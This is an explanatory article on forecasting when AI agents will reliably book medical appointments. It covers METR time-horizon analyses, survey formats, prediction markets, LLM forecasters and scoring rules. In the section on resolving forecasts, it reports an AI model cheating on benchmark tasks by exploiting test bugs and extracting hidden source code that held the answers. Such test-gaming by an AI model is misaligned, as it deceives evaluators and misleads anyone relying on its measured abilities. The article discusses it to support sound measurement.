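A tester can check whether the hazard is constant or rises during a task by comparing how often an agent succeeds in both of two separate attempts (pass^2) with how often it succeeds in one attempt at an otherwise similar task twice as long. If the hazard is constant, the agent will succeed in both attempts at a ten-minute task as often as in one attempt at a twenty-minute task. If the hazard rises, it will succeed less often at the twenty-minute task, because the hazard is higher in the second half than in the first.

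In METR's data, Zhao found no model for which this comparison clearly indicated a falling hazard. It indicated a rising hazard for the five best models in the older data. In the newer data, it did so for nine of the ten best models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The result also depends on the assumptions that a short task is like the beginning of a long one and that the mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't change with length. The data would look the same if the difficulty of tasks for agents rose faster than the time people take to do them. AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding for the paper. Zhao reports having checked that work, but other statisticians have had little time to examine the paper.

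Someone would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths to learn whether the hazard falls or stays constant. Until then, the evidence doesn't justify choosing a curve because it assumes one or the other.

In the October 2026 preprint *Three hazards under one horizon*, Pranay Mahendrakar argues that the competing accounts describe different levels of the same data. According to the subtitle, the 50% trend barely depends on which account is right, but every high-reliability forecast does. The arithmetic above supports the claim about high-reliability forecasts. According to Zhao, Mahendrakar recommends that researchers publish how often an agent succeeds on each task over repeated attempts. Those success rates would be more useful for a booking forecast than a better curve. If routine bookings belong with the easy tasks in the example, the agent succeeds 99% of the time on a ten-minute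 booking. If they belong with the hard ones, it succeeds half the time. The combined curve gives 74.5%, which is wrong in both cases.

### Tasks of the same length

The horizon also doesn't reflect differences in difficulty among tasks that take people equally long. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, separates two meanings of an 80% horizon. The typical horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of that length drawn at random. For example, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time on three-quarters of ten-minute tasks and 35% of the time on the rest has an average success rate of 80%. A forecast about a patient's next request requires the marginal horizon.

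Moss estimated both the typical and the marginal horizon with a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each agent and a difficulty for each task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one was 0.8 minutes, while METR's figure was about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR was in effect reporting the typical horizon, and so overstated the length of tasks that agents can complete with 80% reliability by roughly a factor of ten.

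Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to marginal, because each curve is fitted to every attempt at every task, including the unusually hard ones. Moss conceded that the original claim was wrong but doubted that METR's figure was properly marginal either. Barry had also calculated marginal horizons with a similar model, and his were about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's method had treated errors in the human times as real differences in difficulty. Many tasks have only an estimated time, and those estimates are often far off.

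Kwa and Barry seem to be right about what METR's curve measures, and Barry's explanation for the low result is plausible, but the estimates still differ widely. For a model that Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes. Moss's marginal estimate was about 5 minutes, while Barry's model roughly doubles METR's figure, to 84 minutes. The highest and lowest estimates differ by about four doublings, or 16 months, and they are for a success rate far below what a patient would accept.

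METR's curve assumes that multiplying a task's length by a given amount always makes it harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 26 AI models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with length over most of the range but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, which includes ten-minute tasks. Their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two sets of curves were nearly the same.

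If a three-minute task is about as hard for an agent as a ten-minute one, an agent that completes the first 99% of the time will complete the second almost as often. Most of the seven months in the example would then disappear. But the three-minute figure also came from extending METR's curve, so a forecaster can't correct one part of the calculation and trust the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that an agent's repeated attempts at the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if each attempt succeeded or failed independently at the rate the standard curve predicts. METR reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

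For the booking forecast, an agent can therefore reach 99% only if the requests it always fails make up less than 1% of the total. One brand of portal or one insurer's identity check could cause that many failures. Forecasters can't tell how common such obstacles are from the average length of a booking.

### Why a short task can be hard

By METR's measure, agents can complete software tasks that take a professional a working day, yet they fail many everyday errands that take minutes. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. Task length predicts difficulty well among METR's software tasks but poorly when comparing a programming task with an errand.

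Part of the explanation is that METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can mark the results. Developers can use tasks like these for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that this method has driven gains in programming and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When the task is to make a booking by phone, success is easy to define but practising is difficult, because a model can't call receptionists a million times the way it can repeat a programming exercise.

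Everyday tasks also tend to be messier. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their success improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. If that also applies to bookings, messiness delays the date by a fixed amount without slowing the trend. The messiest of those tasks were still tidier than most real work, so this only weakly supports using METR's doubling time here.

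A task's length also depends partly on whose time the forecaster uses, because people with background knowledge work faster. The researchers found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. METR's human times are closer to those of a contractor or a new employee. A patient who has used the same clinic for years may need two minutes to book an appointment that takes a new patient fifteen.

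In some fields, the time a task takes a person barely predicts whether agents succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time had little connection with how agents did on questions about videos. Kwa mentions a set of paid freelance programming jobs whose price, which should roughly reflect the hours of work, didn't predict success either. The same may be true of telephone calls. An hour on hold adds an hour to a person's time but makes a booking hardly any harder for an agent, while a ten-second question about a missing referral could make the attempt fail. If forecasters use human time for bookings, they should at least leave out the waiting.

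Kwa adds that some tasks are worth automating only when an agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are costly and hard to spot. That is close to the 97.6% calculated earlier for a patient who can't check the booking. People can keep doing short tasks like booking while agents take over longer ones whose results are easy to check.

### Whether the doubling will continue

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times and with failed human attempts included. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that doubles every horizon doesn't change the doubling time. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which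 could change the doubling time, but this hasn't been tested.

Even with a stable estimate of past growth, the forecast date depends on how growth continues. Moss fitted four kinds of growth to METR's data, and all four matched the past about equally well. With steady exponential growth, agents would reach a 50% horizon of one month of work in September 2028. With one form of accelerating growth they would reach it in November 2027, and with growth that levels off they would almost never reach it. The appointment forecast also depends on the kind of growth assumed, since it needs seven or eight more doublings at 99%.

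Kwa thinks there is a good argument that the trend will eventually accelerate, because an AI that could do everything people do could handle tasks of any length. But there is little data on how sharply it would accelerate. In one forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, changing only this assumption moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that progress has already sped up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on an investigation in which METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it was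 very uncertain about this estimate. If *h* doubled every two months instead of four, the 28 to 33 months in the example would shrink to 14 to 17.

That reading would be generous, because the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't examine it.

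In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The tasks agents could complete there were much shorter than METR's trend would suggest. At 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Four months is a short period, and research inside an AI company is very different from calling a clinic. But if performance on real work improves more slowly than test scores, the gap between them will widen every year, so a forecaster can't correct for it by shifting METR's line later by a fixed amount.

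Both findings could be true. Agents may be improving quickly at tasks with a clear right answer but slowly at tasks that call for judgement. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), fits that reading. Newsroom America reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A routine booking calls for much less judgement than designing an evaluation, so the faster trend may be the better guide for bookings once an agent can handle the website or the call.

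### Following the success rate itself

A forecaster can track how often agents succeed, which avoids having to convert human time into difficulty. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues did this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (April 2026), which collected thousands of workers' ratings of AI output on labour-market tasks. In the title, a crashing wave is a sudden change from AI failing a group of tasks to doing them well, and a rising tide is steady improvement across many tasks at once.

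A steep curve of success against task length would suggest waves, because as the horizon passed a given length, AI would quickly go from failing most tasks of that length to succeeding at most of them. The researchers found a much flatter curve. As Nguyen and Fithian note, the time a task takes a human predicted little about whether AI would succeed on this broad range of work. A curve that flat makes horizons nearly useless for forecasting. If *b* were 0.2, for instance, the 80% horizon would be about a thousand times shorter than the 50% horizon, and a small error in the success rate would change either one enormously.

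Mertens and colleagues therefore projected success rates directly, and estimated that by 2029 AI would succeed, on average, 80% to 95% of the time on most text tasks. This forecast is less dramatic than a horizon of months or years, but more relevant to the appointment question because it is a success rate. The 95% threshold is at the top of the projected range, and reaching 99% would require odds of success 5 to 25 times higher than projected.

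However, the projection covers ratings of written work, which don't measure whether an agent completes an errand. A worker can approve a draft letter that needs a small correction, but a booking with the wrong date fails. An average over many kinds of task also doesn't give the rate for any one of them.

The best trend for the booking forecast would come from the booking test itself. The finished question requires the university team to test at least one agent every year, so a trend will gradually emerge from the results. Suppose the best agent succeeds 70% of the time in mid-2027 and 85% in mid-2028. Its odds of success rise from 2.3 to 5.7, a factor of 2.4 in a year. If the odds keep growing at that rate, agents will reach 95% about 16 months later, in late 2029, and 99% in the second half of 2031. Two results are weak evidence of a trend, but this extrapolation doesn't require assuming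 how booking compares with programming.

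## Predicting the date from human and machine judgement

Forecasters have to rely on judgement, whether their own, a panel's or a language model's, to predict how many clinics will hang up on an automated caller in 2028 or whether any developer will build a booking agent. They can't predict either from a trend in test scores.

### Asking for a date

A full date forecast gives the probability that an agent will pass the appointment test by each future date. A single predicted year, such as 2029, leaves out how sure the forecaster is. Few people could draw the whole probability curve, so researchers ask for a few points on it, in one of two formats. In the fixed-years format, forecasters give a probability for each year the researcher names, such as 10% by the end of 2027, 35% by 2029 and 80% by 2035. In the fixed-probabilities format, the researcher chooses the probabilities, usually 10%,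 50% and 90%, and forecasters give the year by which a pass becomes that likely.

The two formats can give dates decades apart, even though they describe the same curve. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants who supplied years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. Participants were assigned to a format at random, so the format almost certainly caused the difference. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

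The survey doesn't show which format gives better forecasts. It also can't show whether individuals contradict themselves, because each participant saw only one format. Forecasters can check their own consistency by answering in both formats. Anyone who names 2030 as the 50% year but gives 30% when asked about 2030 has to change one of the answers.

Changing the event's description made a bigger difference. The 2023 participants gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't. One possible reason is that participants asked about occupations had to start by estimating dates for four particular jobs, including surgeon, and thinking of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Forecasters might also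 give later dates for appointments if they are first asked to picture the most awkward clinic in the country.

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly describes the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The question told participants to think of "feasibility, not adoption", though some may have misread it the same way. Language models drafted most of the report, and researchers checked it.

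The gap persists in the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 1,580 researchers in the analysis put the 50% dates at 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Only about 10% of the people invited responded. AI Impacts also thinks the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the places where it finds participants.

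### A milestone close to booking by phone

Besides these broad questions, the 2023 survey covered 39 separate tasks. One, similar to booking an appointment by phone, is for AI to handle telephone banking "as well as human operators can, without annoying customers more than humans". As described in the survey, this includes many one-off requests, such as helping a customer order a replacement card or find their way around part of the bank's website.

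Participants estimated when this would be "feasible", which meant that one of the best-resourced labs could build it within a year if it chose to. They were told to ignore whether any lab would. A task can therefore be feasible a year before any working system exists, or for decades without anyone building one. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey that instead asked when milestones would be "achieved and made public", which is much closer to passing a published test.

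The combined forecast gave telephone banking at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Its place in the researchers' chart, between building a payment website and fine-tuning a language model, suggests a date of about 2028. But the fixed-years format is too coarse for a date that close, because its shortest horizon for single tasks was ten years. If a participant gives 80% at ten years, the 50% date depends heavily on the curve the researchers draw through the answers. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked about one, five and ten years, which suits near-term tasks better.

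In a post for Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra forecast which errands an AI could do by the end of 2026. She was about 80% sure that it could organise a child's birthday party for roughly 20 guests, and about equally sure that it couldn't organise a typical wedding for 100. The table compares the wording of the party forecast and the banking milestone with the five things a forecast should specify.

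| Part | Telephone banking | Child's birthday party |
|---|---|---|
| Task population | Telephone banking, including unusual requests, with no country or type of bank named | Parties for about 20 guests, with a budget and dietary restrictions |
| Success criterion | As good as human operators and no more annoying | A list of jobs, such as tracking replies and ordering enough food, with no rule for small mistakes |
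| Reliability threshold | Whatever human operators achieve | None |
| Test | None | A trial if practical, otherwise the judgement of friends who know current AI well |
| Date | A year for each probability, or a probability for each year | 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December 2026 |

The biggest gap in the party forecast is that it sets no minimum success rate, so an AI that succeeded with one party in three might or might not count. Cotra does limit the cost, which most forecasters forget to do. The AI may spend about as much on computing as a person would charge for the same work. The finished appointment question has no such limit, so an agent could pass it at $500 a booking.

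### Panels, open surveys and markets

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project that collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists, and the surveys are monthly. Because LEAP returns to the same panel, changes in its forecasts are easier to interpret than changes in AI Impacts' date, which may move partly because different researchers answered.

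LEAP also shows how easily readers can mistake a predicted share of votes for a probability. In one question, panelists predicted what the panel would later say about AI progress. The institute revised its report after a reader explained that it had presented the answers wrongly. For example, a panelist could expect 30% of the panel to say in 2030 that agents book appointments reliably, yet be almost certain that agents won't pass the test.

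AI Digest and the AI Futures Project run a yearly survey that anyone can take. The 2025 edition had eleven questions: five on benchmark scores, four on the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models, one on AI companies' revenue, and one on how many Americans name AI as a top issue. The leaderboard lists 413 forecasters. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland explains that the combined forecast is the median of each forecaster's median.

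These forecasters had a median date of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence, twelve years earlier than AI Impacts' researchers gave at about the same time. The gap is probably partly due to the definitions, since AI Digest's definition covers only cognitive tasks and AI Impacts' covers every task. People who enter an AI forecasting contest may also expect faster progress than most researchers do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about the same on the yearly questions as people who expected it later, so those questions haven't settled which group is right.

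The way researchers combine answers can also change the result. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each participant's three points and then averages the curves. If three people give the appointment question a 60%, 45% and 3% chance by the end of 2028, the average is 36% and the median is 45%. The average gives the lone sceptic more influence, which helps if the sceptic knows something about clinics and hurts if the sceptic misread the question. Gamma curves always reach 100% eventually, so they fit badly when someone thinks the event may never happen. AI Impacts recorded "never" as 100 million years.

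On Metaculus, a forecasting website, anyone can give a probability or a range of dates and update it at any time. The site shows a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Each question has written rules for how it resolves, and those rules can matter more than the question's title. One well-known question is when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so an unannounced system doesn't count. Sarma and colleagues mention that some of the site's rules for general AI include robotics. A reader who takes a date forecast under those rules as a forecast about office work will expect automation too late.

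Prediction markets combine opinions through trading. If a contract pays $1 when an agent passes the appointment test, a price of 40 cents suggests a probability of about 40%. When the payout is years away, the price is slightly lower than the probability because traders could earn interest elsewhere. At 4% a year, a contract with a 40% chance of paying out in two years is worth 37 cents today. Prices can be much less accurate than this in a market with few traders.

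### Adding delays to a trend

A forecaster can start with a trend and adjust it for whatever it leaves out. The projection from METR's data had agents reaching 95% reliability on ten-minute computer tasks 16 to 21 months after May 2026. Suppose a forecaster takes 20 months as the median, with a 10% chance of less than 10 months and a 10% chance of more than 40. The team would probably have to start its last test by October 2028, which is 29 months after May 2026, to leave time for 500 attempts and the follow-up calls. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that agents have the skill by then is 75%.

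Once an agent has the skill, a developer still has to turn it into a product that can use patients' accounts, and be willing to release it. If this takes six months, the skill has to arrive within 23 months, and the probability falls to 60%. If this takes a year, the probability falls to 38%. A forecaster who considers no delay, six months and a year equally likely should average the three probabilities, which gives 58%.

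A forecast should count each reason for delay only once. The 20 months already include a large penalty for using websites, so adding six months because "websites are hard" would count the same problem twice. The forecast should also include reasons for an earlier date. In this example, the pace of progress matters more than the delay. If progress were twice as fast, the median wait would be 10 months, and the probability would be 84% even with a year's delay.

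### Splitting the forecast into steps

The 58% covers booking on websites. To pass the finished question, agents will probably also have to make phone calls, and clinics will have to accept those calls. The table gives invented probabilities for each step, with the website figure rounded to 60%. It assumes that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that the steps don't affect each other once the pace is known.

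| In time for the last test | If progress is fast | If progress is slow | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents book well enough on websites | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Agents book well enough by phone | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Enough clinics accept automated callers | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| All three | 45% | 4% | 24% |

The chance that all three steps happen is the product of conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If agents do learn to use clinics' websites in time, which has a 60% chance, progress has probably been fast, so they are more likely to have learned to make calls as well. Given success on websites, the chance of success by phone rises from 50% to 60%. Given both, the chance that enough clinics cooperate rises from 60% to about 68%. The product is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.68, or about 24%. Multiplying the overall probabilities would give 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6,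 or 18%, which is too low because it treats the steps as independent.

Simple multiplication can also give too high a forecast. If agents become good at phoning, far more patients will use them, and clinics swamped with automated calls may start hanging up, as South Korea's health insurer already lets its staff do. If good phone agents cut the chance of enough clinics cooperating to 40%, the forecast falls to 14%, below the 18% from simple multiplication. Whether better agents make clinics more or less cooperative seems to be one of the main uncertainties in the forecast, and a trend in agents' skill gives no information about it.

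The steps also shouldn't be stricter than the question. An agent doesn't need 95% reliability by phone if it does better online. Suppose the agent can handle 70% of requests through clinics' websites and gets 99% of those right. It then needs to succeed in 86% of the phone requests to reach 95% overall. If 70% of requests need a call instead, it needs to succeed in 93% of them.

Refusals matter less when a patient names several clinics. If 30% of clinics refuse automated callers, and do so independently, all three of a patient's choices will refuse less than 3% of the time. But the chance of refusal is 30% for a patient who names only one clinic, and clinics in the same chain will probably share a policy, so their refusals wouldn't be independent.

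Long lists of steps tend to push a forecast too low. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%. A list of obstacles also tends to omit ways around them. For example, clinics might open a booking channel for agents, as Zocdoc has done, which would make most phone calls unnecessary. A forecaster should compare the product with a direct estimate of the whole event and, if the two are far apart, look for a missing route or a double-counted obstacle.

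### Language models as forecasters

Language models can answer the same questions as people, at any hour and for very little money. The Forecasting Research Institute created ForecastBench to test how well they do. According to Epoch AI, the questions come from prediction markets and from databases of things like armed conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. Models give probabilities before anyone knows the outcomes, so they can't have memorised the answers. Scores run from 0% to 100% and are adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. An uninformed guess gets 50%.

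In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, extended the trend in a straight line and expected models to match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

Metaculus tournaments show a similar gap. In the Spring 2026 Cup, a bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 human entrants, but most of them had answered only some of the questions. The bot also ranked 33rd against the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. Metaculus also pays some of its best forecasters to compete against bots. As a team, they were ahead in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and in May 2026 they were still ahead of every individual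 bot. Stronger models have come out since then.

In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave twelve models summaries of recent news and had them forecast 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. OpenAI's o3 did best on the main set, with a Brier score of 0.135, where answering 50% every time would score 0.25. That was still significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters. When she had the models write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome, o3's score worsened to 0.199.

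These results show that models can be useful general forecasters, but they are weak evidence about the appointment question, mainly because Lu's questions resolved 38 days after the forecast on average, while the appointment question may take more than two years. Recent news and the assumption that little will change help a lot over 38 days, but much less over two years in a field where METR's time horizon has been doubling about every four months.

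Models also have no precedents for the appointment test, whereas they have decades of data for forecasting a share price or an unemployment rate. What a model learned in training may also be out of date. If its information about agents is a year old, the best agents will have gone through about three doublings since, an eightfold increase. News searches can fill some of that gap, but only if the model gives them enough weight. In Lu's study, all twelve models scored worse on science and technology than on politics, though the science and technology questions may have been harder.

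Running one model many times doesn't solve these problems, because every run has the same training and is likely to have the same blind spots. A forecaster will probably learn more from a model by asking it for obstacles missing from the list of steps, or for recent changes in clinics' policies, than by adopting its final probability.

Researchers could test models directly on questions about AI, such as those in AI Digest's 2025 survey, but they would need many more of them. That survey had eleven questions, and none was about an agent running an errand. Even in a 50-question tournament, a forecaster whose forecasts contain a good deal of random error would beat a perfect forecaster 24% of the time, according to a calculation Lu cites.

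## Resolving and scoring a forecast

Before anyone can score a forecast, somebody has to decide whether the event happened. Forecasters call this decision the resolution. For the appointment question, the university team mostly has to check whether the count reaches 475. The count depends on how the team treats behaviour that its rules don't cover, and two benchmark results from 2026 show how much such choices can matter.

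### One test, several outcomes

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon depends on what METR does with such attempts:

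| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

A forecast that this model's horizon would exceed 24 hours was wrong under the first rule and right under the other two. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it wasn't a neutral compromise. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust, so a forecast that required a robust measurement couldn't resolve.

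A result can also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that an AI has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's technology. On the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it keeps. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. These changes mattered more than how much reasoning the model did, since Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapted harness with its reasoning effort set to "none".

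OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Comparing scores from different harnesses can therefore greatly exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW's own journalists, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

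OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products. The company benefits from the higher score, but its recommendation is sound for forecasts about what users can do with an agent. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. If a forecast said that an AI would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by September 2026 but didn't name a harness, people could now reasonably disagree about whether it was right.

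A forecast that an agent will do a task "as well as people" needs to define that phrase. According to ARC Prize, people can solve every one of its games, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public ones, because the score also depends on how few moves a player needs.

### Rules to fix in advance

An agent that invents facts already fails under the appointment question's wording, but an agent could succeed in other dubious ways. It might reserve a slot at all three clinics, keep the best one and cancel the others before the five days are up. Under the current wording, that counts as a success because only one booking remains at the end. The team may want to forbid this practice, which keeps slots from other patients, but must do so before the first attempt.

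The rules should also cover the harness, meaning the supporting software. Because the question is whether any agent can pass, the developer should be free to choose the harness, as long as it stays the same throughout the test. A question about which company has the best booking agent might require a common harness instead.

The forecaster also has to say which published figure counts. A change like METR's correction of March 2026 could reverse the answer to a question that had already resolved. For the appointment question, corrections could count until the publication deadline of 31 March 2029. The wording doesn't cover what happens if the team runs a test but misses that deadline. Voiding the question seems fairer than resolving it "no", because a late table isn't evidence that agents failed.

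The team must also be free to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR acknowledges that the company could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Still, if a developer blocks a report, a forecast that depends on it may never resolve, and developers would probably block the reports they disliked. The question bars the team from taking developers' money, and it should also bar agreements that give a developer a veto over what the team publishes.

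Rules for voiding a question change what a probability means. The appointment question is void if nobody runs the test, so a 40% forecast means a 40% chance that an agent passes if the team tests one. If there is an 80% chance of a test, the chance that an agent takes the test and passes is 32%.

### True reliability and the test result

Forecasting an agent's reliability is different from forecasting its test result. Someone who is certain that an agent is 99.5% reliable should give it only a 22% chance of passing the 299-attempt test with no failures, even though the test is meant to demonstrate only 99% reliability.

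Usually the forecaster is unsure about the reliability as well. Suppose she thinks the best agent in the last 500-patient test has a 30% chance of being 93% reliable, a 30% chance of being 95% reliable and a 40% chance of being 97% reliable. If every request is possible, such agents reach 475 successes 4%, 55% and 99% of the time. She should average those figures, weighted by how likely she thinks each reliability is:

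0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 55% + 0.4 × 99% = 57%

She is 70% sure that the agent's reliability is at least 95%, but should give only 57% to a pass.

The result will be evidence about the agent's reliability but won't settle it. By Bayes' rule, after a pass she should be about 98% sure that the agent is at least 95% reliable. After a failure, she should still think there is a 33% chance that it is that reliable.

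An agent can become reliable months before it passes the test that resolves the forecast. If the team tests agents once a year, an agent may reach 95% reliability in February but not pass until November. The forecast is about the date it passes, so a forecaster who predicts when it will reach 95% reliability will tend to give dates that are too early.

### Scores that reward honesty

Because the Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), a forecast of 40% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *f*. Her expected score is

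*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *f*² − 2*pf* + *p*

= (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on what she states, and the squared term reaches its minimum of zero only when *f* = *p*. She therefore expects her best score only when she states what she believes. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper.

Scoring a forecast by the absolute difference between it and the outcome can reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that if a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and states *f*, the expected difference is *p* + *f*(1 − 2*p*). If she believes 40%, this is 0.4 + 0.2*f*, which is lowest when she states 0%. If she believes 60%, it is lowest when she states 100%.

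The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is again better. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalises confident mistakes:

| Probability given to an event that then happens | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
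| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score hardly distinguishes between forecasts of 1% and 0.1%, although the first treats the event as ten times as likely. The logarithmic score does distinguish between them, but a single forecast of 0% for an event that then happens makes a forecaster's average infinitely bad, permanently. A contest can prevent this by setting a minimum forecast, such as 0.1%. Either score is suitable for most forecasts about the appointment test, which will probably be between 5% and 95%.

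### Scoring a forecast of a date

Suppose forecasters A and B give the probability that an agent will meet the threshold by the end of each of three successive years. An agent meets it in mid-2027.

| Deadline | Met? | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's Brier score | B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | No | 30% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| End of 2027 | Yes | 60% | 30% | 0.16 | 0.49 |
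| End of 2028 | Yes | 80% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Mean | | | | 0.097 | 0.22 |

A clearly wins in the end, but B was ahead at the end of 2026, with a score of 0.01 to A's 0.09. B gave lower probabilities than A on every date, and the forecaster with the lower probabilities leads as long as the event has not happened.

The final ranking depends entirely on the year in which an agent meets the threshold:

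| Threshold met | A's mean score | B's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| During 2026 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| During 2027 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| During 2028 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| After 2028 | 0.36 | 0.15 |

A gives a 60% chance to the years in which A wins, and B gives a 70% chance to the years in which B wins, so both could reasonably expect to win. One date decides all three rows of the first table, so A's win is much weaker evidence of skill than three separate wins would be.

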